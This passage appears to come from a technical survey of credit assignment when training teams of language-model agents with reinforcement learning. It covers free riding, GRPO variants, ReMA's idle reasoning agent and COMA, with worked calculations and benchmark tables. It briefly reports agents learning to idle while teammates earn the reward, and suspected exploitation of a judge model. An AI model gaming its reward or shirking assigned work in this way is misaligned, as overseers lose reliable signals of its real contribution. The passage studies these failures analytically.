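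Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four team sizes, including one agent working alone, so some of the gain comes from a better model rather than better teamwork. After training, a team with eight hires beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. The team did worse on some coding tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks on which it scored 41.6% and the single agent 48.3%.

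The team also writes far more text than a single agent. When Zarov and colleagues made one agent write as many tokens as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the benchmarks where the team had been ahead, but took about three times as long. The team's main advantage is therefore speed.

The shared advantage didn't work alone. The training recipe gave it several kinds of support:

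- **A deadline.** The time limit rose from two hours to just over five. Working in parallel let a team earn more before time ran out, and most tasks gave partial scores, so an unfinished attempt still provided a useful signal.
- **Large batches.** Each update used 200 groups of 16 rollouts at first and up to 900 later, which is 3,200 to 14,400 rollouts.
- **A penalty for hiring too few agents.** The penalty grew with the number of positions that the CEO left empty. This encourages the CEO to hire, but an idle specialist fills a position just as well as a busy one.

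Even these batches were small for the purpose. Divided equally among the 147 training environments, 14,400 rollouts come to about 98 each. If an agent checked its work in half of them, then by the two-standard-error rule used earlier, the benefit would be detectable in one update only if checking raised the success rate by at least about 20 percentage points. Smaller benefits have to add up over many updates. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that their batches were too small for such noisy training and doubt that the recipe alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

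Avalon-M1 doesn't compare the shared advantage with any form of individual credit, and it has no single-agent baseline trained on the same environments with the same amount of computing power. It shows that useful teamwork can develop without individual credit, but not whether individual credit would have worked better.

It is also hard to tell how much the agents in the trained teams free ride. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. On long tasks, however, the amount of code grew only as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. Idle specialists could explain this, but so could tasks that need only a fixed amount of code. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on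 tasks with a fixed specification, which supports the second explanation.

### Does a team reward make agents cooperative?

Under a team reward, an agent never has to give up its own reward to benefit others. Zarov and colleagues tested what happens when an agent does have to make that trade-off by putting saved versions of the model into games that weren't part of training.

In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their endowment at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

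In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff of four tokens and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. As training went on, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often in their written reasoning, but openly selfish reasoning did not increase.

Some results were more favourable. In a game between two teams, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team at step 50 but only 10–12% near the end. But they kept much of what they saved for themselves, and the pool that would have benefited everyone never received more than 1%. In a fishing game, agents stayed close to the sustainable quota at every stage.

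Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional, with agents continuing to cooperate where rules enforced it or where it benefited them during the game, but cooperating less where it depended on trust. This is consistent with the training, in which whatever helped the team also raised each agent's own reward. The model therefore had no reason to learn to contribute when doing so helps the team but not the agent.

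The tests can't show that the team reward caused the changes, because there was no comparison model trained with another signal. They also began at step 50, a quarter of the way through training, and the results varied widely from step to step. Testing only the model from step 100 would have suggested that training had made it much more generous, while testing only the model from step 150 would have suggested the opposite.

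### Training only the orchestrator

For its Kimi K2.5 model, the Chinese company Moonshot instead trained only the orchestrator, which directs a swarm of sub-agents, and kept the sub-agents' weights frozen. Zhang reports that the swarm can include up to 100 sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, the Kimi team trained only the orchestrator because credit among the agents was ambiguous and joint training was unstable.

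Frozen sub-agents can't learn to idle, because no update reinforces their behavior when the team succeeds without their help. Only the orchestrator learns from the team reward, which it uses to improve which tasks it delegates and how it describes them. The sub-agents still add noise to that reward, since their work varies from one attempt to the next.

The drawback is that the sub-agents never improve. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out that if the developer later uses the updated weights for both roles, the orchestrator has to work with sub-agents that behave differently from the ones it trained with.

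Wu and colleagues offer a rare direct comparison of shared and individual credit. Their system answers research questions by sending sub-agents to search the web, and they train the sub-agents together with the agent that sends them. With shared credit, every sub-agent receives the team's advantage. With their method, LEAD-RL, a judge model labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A sub-agent with a helpful report receives the team's advantage only when that advantage is positive, one with a harmful report only when it is negative, and one with a neutral report in either case. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, LEAD-RL scored 2.49 percentage points higher than shared credit. It also cut the longest chain of dependent tool calls by 24.5%.

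The labels change what the sub-agents learn to maximise, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a filter on credit and stress that a correct final answer remains the only team reward. Suppose the team succeeds half the time whatever a particular sub-agent writes, and A is +1 after a success and −1 after a failure. Before scaling, the average signal is +0.5 for a report that the judge labels helpful, 0 for a neutral one and −0.5 for a harmful one, whereas all three would average zero under shared credit. The sub-agent therefore learns to write reports that the judge labels helpful, even if they make no difference to the answer.

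That may be a good thing to teach, especially since the judge is given the correct answer and the evidence. But it means LEAD-RL's advantage could come from this extra supervision rather than from dividing the team's reward more accurately.

### One policy in several roles

Most of the successful systems in this section use parameter sharing, which changes how laziness can arise. When two agents have separate weights, the busy one improves and the idle one stays unskilled. Agents that share weights are one policy in two contexts, so much of what the policy learns in the busy role carries over to the idle role. In the Fetch example, agent 2 would pick up agent 1's skill, and its joining in would eventually stop hurting the team. This probably explains why sharing weights solved the problem for Sunehag and colleagues.

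Bad habits can spread in the same way. Suppose checking one's work raises the expected reward by 0.10 in role A but lowers it by 0.04 in role B, where it mostly wastes tokens. With separate weights, the agent in role A learns to check and the agent in role B learns not to. If a single shared parameter controls checking in both roles, the combined effect is +0.06 and both agents learn to check. If the benefit in role A is only 0.02, the combined effect is −0.02 and both learn not to check, even though checking helps in role A.

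Sharing all weights also makes it hard for agents to divide up work. Suppose two agents stand at opposite ends of a narrow corridor. If they have the same weights and see the same thing, each enters with the same probability p, so the chance that exactly one enters is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A role label solves this because the policy can learn that agent 1 goes first. Sunehag and colleagues found that such labels helped in Switch, a game in which the agents had to pass each other in corridors. In another of their games, sharing weights caused problems because one agent's actions were worth ten times as much as the other's.

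However, a label that lets agents specialise also lets one of them learn to do nothing. Language models respond strongly to their prompts, so shared weights may prevent free riding less well in a team of language models than they did among agents in a maze. In Avalon-M1's software teams, the agents had identical weights, but the lead engineer made twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists and spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. An auditor therefore has to measure each role separately, because a model that is capable in one role may contribute nothing in another.

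When every token gets the same advantage, a role that writes three words contributes far less to the update than a role that writes thousands. The model's later behavior in the role that writes little may then depend mainly on what it learned in the roles that write more.

### When a shared reward is a reasonable choice

A shared reward is a sensible starting point if the following conditions hold:

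- The agents have no conflicting rewards of their own, and any charge for effort is smaller than the benefit of that effort to the team.
- The agents are competent enough at the start that their attempts to help rarely get in the way. Zarov and colleagues first trained their model on 38,374 examples from a stronger one, whereas the agents in the maze experiments started from nothing.
- Success doesn't depend on several agents changing their behaviour at once, or they can coordinate step by step.
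- The reward varies between attempts. If a team always fails or always succeeds, comparing its attempts teaches it nothing, and partial scores can help.
- There are enough rollouts to detect what one agent's choice is worth. If the reward has a standard deviation of σ and the choice changes its average by δ, the two-standard-error rule calls for about 8σ²/δ² rollouts of each option. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many rollouts.

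The right response depends on which condition fails. If there are too few rollouts, a less noisy signal with the same average can help. If an unskilled agent gets in its teammates' way, a less noisy signal only teaches it to stand aside sooner. In that case, it makes more sense to train the agent separately first or let it share weights with a skilled one.

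## Group-relative estimates: which rollouts are compared

A team reward becomes less noisy if the designer subtracts what the team usually earns on that task. A critic can predict that amount, but for a language model the critic is often about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the critic by running the same task several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. When one model answers one question, it's clear which attempts to compare. With a team, the designer could compare whole team rollouts, alternative replies by one agent, or the agents in a single episode. This choice can decide whether training rewards agents for contributing or for free riding.

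Researchers have studied credit assignment much less for teams than for single models. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 credit assignment methods in reinforcement learning for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Only four were for multi-agent systems.

### The formula

For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

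Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. This is the form in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a search team whose three agents rewrite the query, rerank the results and write the answer. Some versions leave out σ.

The mean μ includes the rollout under evaluation. The leave-one-out form compares Rᵢ with μ₋ᵢ, the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. Since μ = Rᵢ/G + μ₋ᵢ · (G − 1)/G,

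Rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G · (Rᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)

The factor is the same for every rollout, so using the group mean instead of the leave-one-out mean only rescales the update. If five of eight rollouts succeed, the group mean μ is 0.625, and the signals are +0.375 for a success and −0.625 for a failure. The leave-one-out signals are +0.429 and −0.714, and multiplying them by the factor, 7/8, gives the first pair.

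The mean reward of a small group is a rough estimate of the expected reward. With a leave-one-out baseline and G rollouts, the error adds 1/(G − 1) of the reward's variance to the signal, which is 14% with eight rollouts and 100% with two. *CoRPO* points out that groups usually hold 4 to 16 rollouts and that the mean falls below the true expected reward in about half of them, which inflates every advantage in the group. It therefore keeps the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct. When a team earns partial credit, this stops the best of several failed rollouts from reinforcing every agent in it, including idle ones. But when the whole group fails, useful messages also get a negative signal.

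### Comparing whole team rollouts

The simplest choice is to compare whole team rollouts, as Avalon-M1 does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their version MAGRPO in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each turn, MAGRPO adds up the joint rewards from that turn to the end of the rollout and subtracts the group's average for the same sum. Every agent gets this difference, which is not divided by σ.

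*DecArena* also compares complete team rollouts of the same task, but it normalises the rewards and assigns the result to each decision an agent made. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a message, so a short message counts as much as a long one. In a successful rollout, "I agree" gets as much weight as a teammate's full solution. When every token carries equal weight, as in Avalon-M1, a two-word reply has little effect on the model.

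Comparing team rollouts of the same task removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, but not the noise caused by teammates' choices.

Liu and colleagues trained two small coding agents that couldn't communicate. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. The joint reward covered structure, syntax and passed tests, with a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. On a set of problems chosen because two agents could sensibly split them, training raised the test pass rate from 40.1% to 71.2% and the cooperation score from 24.0% to 83.7%. A single model with slightly more parameters than the pair passed 63.4% of the tests, or 66.7% after its own training.

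Results were worse on ordinary problems. Many tasks in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, are too simple to divide, and Liu and colleagues found that these tasks led to invalid cooperation, such as a main function that merely wraps the helper. The agent that writes the wrapper gets the same advantage as the agent that solved the problem. This does not hurt the team on a task that one function can solve, but the habit could carry over to tasks where a second contribution would help.

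### Comparing one agent's replies at one turn

Rollouts of a conversation between agents soon diverge. If a coder and a tester take turns, the prompt for the second turn contains the code and tests from the first, which differ between rollouts. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes this as a weakness of ordinary GRPO in multi-agent workflows, and *Stronger-MAS* states that averaging over such different situations biases the advantage.

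The mean of the other rollouts is a valid baseline because their outcomes don't depend on what this agent writes now, so "biases" is too strong a word for subtracting it. But it is a poor baseline because it ignores the quality of the first-turn code. Suppose the team succeeds 90% of the time after good first-turn code and 10% of the time after bad code, with a group mean of 0.5. After good code, the squared signal is always 0.25. A baseline of 0.9 would lower its average to 0.09. The group mean therefore makes the tester's update nearly three times as noisy as it needs to be.

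AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, compares replies written in identical situations. At each turn, an agent writes several replies to the same prompt (four in the experiments), so all the replies in a group share the same agent, turn and history. The environment scores each reply, the algorithm compares the scores, and the conversation continues from the best reply.

This helps protect against free riding. If what an agent writes makes no difference, all four replies get the same score and the signal is zero. In the first section's example, "I agree" earned +0.4 whenever the other three agents solved the problem, but here it would earn nothing.

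The method also has limitations. It scores a reply by the reward at that turn, so a reply that helps only in later turns gets no credit for that. Each agent practises with teammates whose replies were the best of four, while in use a teammate would normally write only one. The trainer must also be able to return to the same situation several times, which is easy with a puzzle or a code sandbox but harder with a live website. As Zhang notes, feeding a model the same text again doesn't restore an external environment.

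AT-GRPO's rewards also leave some room for idleness. Besides the team reward, the tester gets a local reward equal to the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes. A test that checks whether 1 equals 1 would always pass, so only the team reward can encourage tests that find mistakes.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO made the team worse than before training on all six coding and mathematics benchmarks. These are some of the results:

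| Benchmark | Team before training | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 36.6% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 16% | 30% | 96% |
| Plan-Path (route planning) | 71% | 96% | 93% |

*Stronger-MAS* attributes the losses to the mixed histories. But with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO lowered only one of nine scores, from 35.9% to 35.0%, although its rollouts diverge in the same way. Something else must have contributed to the larger model's losses. AT-GRPO also changes how the team generates its rollouts, so comparing it with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of grouping.

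### Pooling the roles

A third design keeps whole team rollouts but computes a separate mean for each role. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Dr. MAS* because a single mean can suit some roles poorly. Although all roles share the same final reward, their averages differ because roles act in different rollouts and take different numbers of turns.

In a group of eight rollouts with one success, μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33. One agent acts only after a checker approves the draft, which happens in the successful rollout and in one failed rollout. The average reward over this agent's turns is 0.5. With pooled statistics, its signals are +2.65 and −0.38, an average of +1.13. With its own mean and standard deviation, they are +1 and −1.

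The offset of 1.13 doesn't change what the agent learns on average, because a constant baseline error cancels out. It does make the updates larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues show that, leaving aside a correlation term which they expect to be small, pooling multiplies the mean squared update by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation over the turns of agent k. In the example this is 3.6. Their formal result describes what happens as the factor grows without limit. With pass-or-fail rewards in a small group it can't grow that far. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, it can't exceed 7. That could still cause the sudden spikes in update size that they observed.

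In the experiments, using separate statistics raised the average score over 16 attempts by 5.6% for a two-agent mathematics team and by 15.2% for a three-agent search team, compared with ordinary GRPO. The spikes largely disappeared. These gains in team performance and stability don't show whether any agent was idle before or after the change.

A per-role mean can also erase a signal. If an agent acts in only one rollout of the group, its average is that rollout's reward, and its advantage is zero however well it did. More generally, if the agent took n of its turns in the group and nᵢ of them were in rollout i, then

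Rᵢ − μₖ = (1 − nᵢ/n) · (Rᵢ − μₖ,₋ᵢ)

where the last term is the agent's mean over the other rollouts. The factor now varies between rollouts. Rollouts in which the agent took many turns have weaker signals per turn, so this is no longer the harmless rescaling of the ordinary group mean.

The four published methods divide up as follows:

| Method | What it compares | What receives the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
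| MAGRPO (Liu and colleagues) | The team's remaining reward at each turn, across team rollouts | Every agent's reply at that turn |
| *DecArena* | The team's reward across team rollouts | Every decision in the rollout |
| AT-GRPO (*Stronger-MAS*) | One agent's replies to the same prompt | Each reply separately |
| Dr. MAS (Feng and colleagues) | The team's reward across the turns of one role | Every turn of that role |

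### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ matters most when roles have rewards on different scales. Suppose a planner's reward averages 5 with a standard deviation of 10, while a checker's averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the designer pools them, the mean is 2.75, and nearly every reply by the checker, good or bad, gets a negative signal. The pooled σ is about 7.5, so the difference in signal between a good and a bad check also shrinks to a fraction of what it would be with the checker's own σ. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each role solves both problems.

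When each role has its own weights, dividing each role's rewards by a separate σ acts like giving each role a different learning rate. When the roles share weights, it also changes how much each role's reward counts relative to the others. Suppose longer messages raise the planner's reward by 1 and lower the checker's by 0.3. The sum rises by 0.7, so training on the raw rewards favours longer messages. If σ is 10 for the planner and 1 for the checker, the scaled effects are +0.1 and −0.3. The sum then falls by 0.2, so training favours shorter messages.

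Dividing by the standard deviation σ also changes how much each task counts. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every one fails. In a large group, the average update then follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p. This function still rises with p, so the update on each task still favors success, but when tasks share a model, very easy and very hard tasks get more weight than they would without the division.

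A small penalty for effort can become a large signal in the same way. Suppose a team's reward includes a token penalty like the one in s3, and all eight rollouts of an easy task succeed. Four of them get 0.85, and the other four, which used slightly more tokens, get 0.84. The mean is 0.845 and σ is 0.005, so the signals are +1 and −1. A success and a failure would get the same signals in a group where half the rollouts fail, so an agent that saves a few tokens by saying nothing is reinforced as strongly as one that solves a hard problem. Without dividing by σ, the signals would be ±0.005. A designer who penalises token use should therefore check how large the penalty is after normalisation.

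### Comparing agents inside one episode

When agents have their own rewards, a designer could also skip the repeated rollouts and compare the agents with one another. In a public goods game, this reinforces free riding even when contributing would increase an agent's own reward. The following is a worked calculation, not an experimental result.

In the four-agent game from the first section, let cᵢ be 1 if agent i contributes and 0 if it keeps its unit, let C be the number of contributors, and let m be the multiplier. Agent i earns

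(1 − cᵢ) + m · C/4

The average over the four agents is 1 − C/4 + m · C/4. Subtracting it from the agent's own payoff leaves

C/4 − cᵢ

The multiplier drops out because every agent gets the same share of the pool. Comparing agents therefore cancels the benefit of contributing and leaves only the cost. When an agent contributes, C/4 rises by 0.25 and cᵢ rises by 1, so the agent's signal, C/4 − cᵢ, falls by 0.75.

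| Multiplier | Effect of contributing on the agent's own payoff | Effect on its payoff minus the episode's mean | Effect when the mean covers eight episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.09 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −0.75 | +0.34 |

At a multiplier of 6 there is no dilemma, because an agent gains 0.5 by contributing no matter what the others do. If all four contribute, they earn 6 each instead of 1. Yet comparing agents within the same episode trains all of them to keep their units. If they all contribute, every signal is zero, so the best outcome gets no reinforcement.

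The group's average payoff fails as a baseline because each agent's own action changes it. Subtracting it trains each agent to maximise its own payoff minus the average, and these differences always add up to zero across the four agents. The agents therefore become rivals, even in a game where their interests agree. If they all receive a team reward instead, their rewards are identical and each agent's signal is always zero.

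None of the four systems in the earlier table compares agents this way. But it could happen by accident if software groups samples by task and the agents have their own rewards. In that case the group usually contains several episodes, which weakens the effect. If the mean covers G episodes of four agents each, contributing changes the signal by

(m/4 − 1) − (m − 1)/(4G)

At a multiplier of 6, the sign is right only with three or more episodes. The group needs to be larger when contributing increases reward only slightly. At a multiplier of 4.4, for example, it needs at least nine episodes. Comparing each agent only with itself in other episodes gives the right sign at any group size above one.

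### ReMA's idle reasoning agent

The way the training objective spreads a group-relative advantage over turns can also do harm. The best-known case is ReMA, whose reasoning agent often ended up returning blanks or copying the planner. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

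To measure this idleness, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one agent's message in every layer and recorded how far its predictions for the next message shifted. A small shift means the message had little influence. Blank messages score low, and a copy of an earlier message should too, because the model can still attend to the original. A confident mistake can shift the next message a great deal, so a high score doesn't mean the message was useful.

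In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Prompting the reasoning agent never to give trivial replies, and the planner to leave the final calculation to it, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. After 150 steps, the training reward collapsed to zero. This collapse can't be successful free riding, because that requires the team to still earn some reward. The late measurements may partly reflect a model that was breaking down.

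#### Does the division by turns explain it?

ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by T, the number of turns in the rollout. Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns a short and a long rollout that begin the same way and end with the same reward. At a given turn, the short rollout has the larger effect on the model unless the long rollout's contribution before the division is at least T_long/T_short times as large as the short rollout's.

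The theorem concerns only the size of the effect, and the advantage determines its direction. This is why it doesn't support the November 2025 preprint's claim that training penalises short failures less. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −0.50 in a two-turn rollout and only −0.17 in a six-turn one. If short and long rollouts each succeed half the time, both average zero and the division favours neither. It can't reverse a correct preference either, provided the baseline equals the team's expected reward at the moment of choice. An option's average signal is its success rate minus the baseline, divided by T. The better option is above the baseline and the worse one below it, whichever takes fewer turns. (The abstract published at ICLR 2026 still presents Zhang and colleagues' analysis as showing why lazy behaviour naturally arises.)

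The division can still encourage idleness if the baseline doesn't reflect the team's chance of success when the agent chooses whether to work. ReMA's baseline is the average for the whole task, say 0.6. After a good plan, the team might succeed 90% of the time whether or not the reasoning agent works. A blank that leads to a two-turn rollout then averages +0.15 per turn, and real work that leads to six turns averages +0.05. After a bad plan, with a 30% chance of success, the blank averages −0.15 and real work −0.05. The division therefore favours blanks when the chance of success is above the baseline and longer exchanges when it is below. A model that sees the plan could learn to idle only after plans that look good. This would fit the ELLIPSE example, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

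#### The remedy and its results

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and adds a bonus for influence. To measure a message's influence, the method compares the probability of the next message with and without that message in view. A single comparison may depend on the exact wording, so the method averages over messages with similar meanings from all the rollouts. It then standardises this score and adds a tenth of it to the outcome advantage. Zhang and colleagues call the score "Shapley-inspired", although it does not average over possible teams as a Shapley value does.

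The formula in the preprint appears to have the wrong sign. It defines influence as

log p(next message | this message hidden) − log p(next message | full history)

If a message raises the probability of the next one from 5% to 20%, the score is −1.39, so adding it to the advantage would penalise influential messages. The intended sign is presumably the reverse, since the aim is to discourage trivial messages. Even with the sign reversed, the bonus changes what the agents learn to maximise. If every rollout in a group succeeds, the outcome advantages are all zero, but the bonus still rewards the agent whose partner follows its messages most closely.

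The method also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It rewards a restart if hiding that work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | One agent, GRPO | Two agents, untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
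| 7 billion | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA's training improved the team's average at every size, despite the small drop on MATH500. But a single agent did better than ReMA at every size, which shows that the idle agent hurt the team's performance. Dr. MAMR did better than both, though part of its advantage may come from extra training data, because Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of restarting.

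They also removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter system:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With the division by T restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
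| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the largest difference among the Dr. MAMR versions there is two problems. The versions rank in the same order on OlympiadBench, which is much larger. Both the division and the missing influence bonus seem to hurt, but these scores don't measure how much each affected idleness. The reward settings matter too, since *ReMA* (2025) reports that the two agents sometimes reversed roles under different settings.

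Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after 30 steps, and they suspect that the agents learned to exploit the judge. The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation, because it adds the judge's score to the probability ratio that GRPO, like PPO, uses to limit each update, rather than to the advantage. Suppose the limit is 20% and the judge gives a good turn 0.9. The ratio starts near 1 and rises to about 1.9, above the limit of 1.2, so a successful rollout no longer reinforces that turn, while a failed rollout still penalises it. If the code follows the formula, the model was learning almost entirely from penalties when it came to its best-rated turns, and the collapse is weak evidence about whether scoring individual turns can prevent idleness.

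## Counterfactual baselines: what else the same agent might have done

Comparing a successful team's reward with that of other rollouts doesn't show which agent made the difference. A counterfactual baseline limits the comparison to one agent by holding its teammates' actions fixed. It subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have earned on average if this agent had drawn its action again from its own policy. The resulting signal is positive if the agent did better than it usually does in that situation, and zero if none of its usual alternatives would have changed the outcome.

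Wolpert and Tumer proposed such a signal in 2001 and called it "aristocrat utility". Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, restate it for agents that act simultaneously:

Uᵢ = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σₐ′ πᵢ(a′) · R(a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, a₋ᵢ denotes its teammates' actions, and the sum runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken. Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on aᵢ, the utility ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team reward does. This term is the baseline that removed all the noise from the agent's updates in the four-agent game with a team reward.

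### COMA

Computing this utility requires the reward for actions that the agent didn't take. In most environments nobody can go back and try them. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore trained a critic to predict those rewards. Their method, COMA, works as follows:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes, each choosing its actions from its own history alone.
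2. The trainer fits a central critic, Q(s, a), which takes the full state s and the actions of all the agents and predicts the team's total reward from that point on. Only training uses this critic.
3. For each agent at each step, the critic takes the teammates' actual actions as input and outputs one value for every action the agent could have taken.
4. The trainer averages these values, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and subtracts the average from the value of the action it took.
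5. The policy gradient update uses the difference as the agent's training signal.

As a formula, the signal is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

The third step needs only one forward pass, meaning one run of the network. If five agents have ten actions each, a critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic needs ten, because the teammates' actions are part of the input.

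COMA also avoids a problem that had kept earlier researchers from using aristocrat utility. The utility depends on the agent's policy, so the correct values change whenever the policy does, which is a problem for a method that learns a fixed value for each action. The term COMA subtracts contributes zero to the policy gradient on average, so its dependence on the policy does not cause this problem.

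### An idle agent in a successful team

Suppose agents A and B act at the same moment, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them works. A works 60% of the time and B 30%, so the team succeeds 72% of the time. The table compares B's counterfactual advantage with the signal B gets from a team reward minus a baseline of 0.72.

| A | B | Team reward | Team reward minus 0.72 | B's counterfactual advantage |
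| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | 1 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Works | Idles | 1 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Idles | Works | 1 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| Idles | Idles | 0 | −0.72 | −0.30 |

In the second row, B idles while A solves the problem. The team reward reinforces B's idling by 0.28. The team would have succeeded whatever B did, so the counterfactual baseline is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 1 = 1, and B's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

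The zero stops that success from reinforcing B's idleness, but it doesn't penalise B. B receives a penalty only in the last row, where its work would have mattered. Averaged over what A does, B gets +0.28 for working and −0.12 for idling in both columns, because this kind of baseline doesn't change the team's goal. B therefore learns to work as long as A sometimes idles.

Once A works every time, only the first two rows can occur. B's advantage is then zero whatever it does, so it keeps working 30% of the time. If the designer also subtracts 0.01 from the reward when B works, B's advantage is −0.007 for working and +0.003 for idling. A adds no noise to obscure this difference, so B learns to idle. That is correct for this reward, because B's work is redundant. A designer who wants B to work has to give it a task that A can't do.

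A counterfactual baseline doesn't always reduce noise, either. If a single parameter controls B's choice, as in the earlier examples, the variance of B's update is 0.024 with the counterfactual baseline and 0.020 with the constant baseline of 0.72. B rarely works, but when it works while A idles, the update is very large. The counterfactual baseline helps more when many teammates affect the reward independently, as in the four-agent game.

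### COMA's record

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles with three to five units on each side. All units received one shared reward for damage, kills and victory, and each could see only as far as it could shoot. These are the average win rates after training, in percent:

| Units on each side | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Central critic that predicts from the state alone | Central critic with an ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written script |
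| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The comparison with the "ordinary baseline" column is the best test of the counterfactual idea, because that method also had a central critic for joint actions but subtracted the predicted value of the state instead of a counterfactual baseline. COMA beat it by 4 to 10 points. On the last map, though, COMA's average win rate was well below that of a script that told the units to run forward and attack one enemy at a time.

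Later comparisons were much less favourable. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks and found that COMA was among the weakest on most of them. One of its competitors, MAA2C, has a central critic that predicts from the state alone, like the method in the third column above. COMA had beaten that method on every map in 2017, but MAA2C now beat COMA on all 19 tasks outside the simple matrix games. These are some of the scores (higher is better, and scales differ between tasks):

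| Task | COMA | MAA2C | Multi-agent PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft, "3s5z" map | 18.90 | 19.95 | 20.39 |
| StarCraft, "corridor" map | 7.75 | 8.97 | 17.14 |
| Communication task (Speaker-Listener) | −30.40 | −10.71 | −10.68 |
| Foraging, four agents on a 15 × 15 grid | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Warehouse, four robots on the smallest map | 1.16 | 32.50 | 49.42 |

Bad settings are unlikely to explain all of this, because Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also found COMA among the weakest algorithms, but they used default settings. In a cooperative cooking game, COMA scored 0.2 and MAA2C scored 287. COMA beat MAA2C on two of three tasks in which agents spread out to cover landmarks.

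Some evidence suggests that COMA's implementation matters. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a version of COMA with separate networks for the value function and the baseline outperformed single-agent PPO on standard cooperative tasks. But the paper included single-agent PPO to show that the tasks required coordination, so this result provides little evidence about how COMA compares with multi-agent PPO.

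### What goes wrong with the critic

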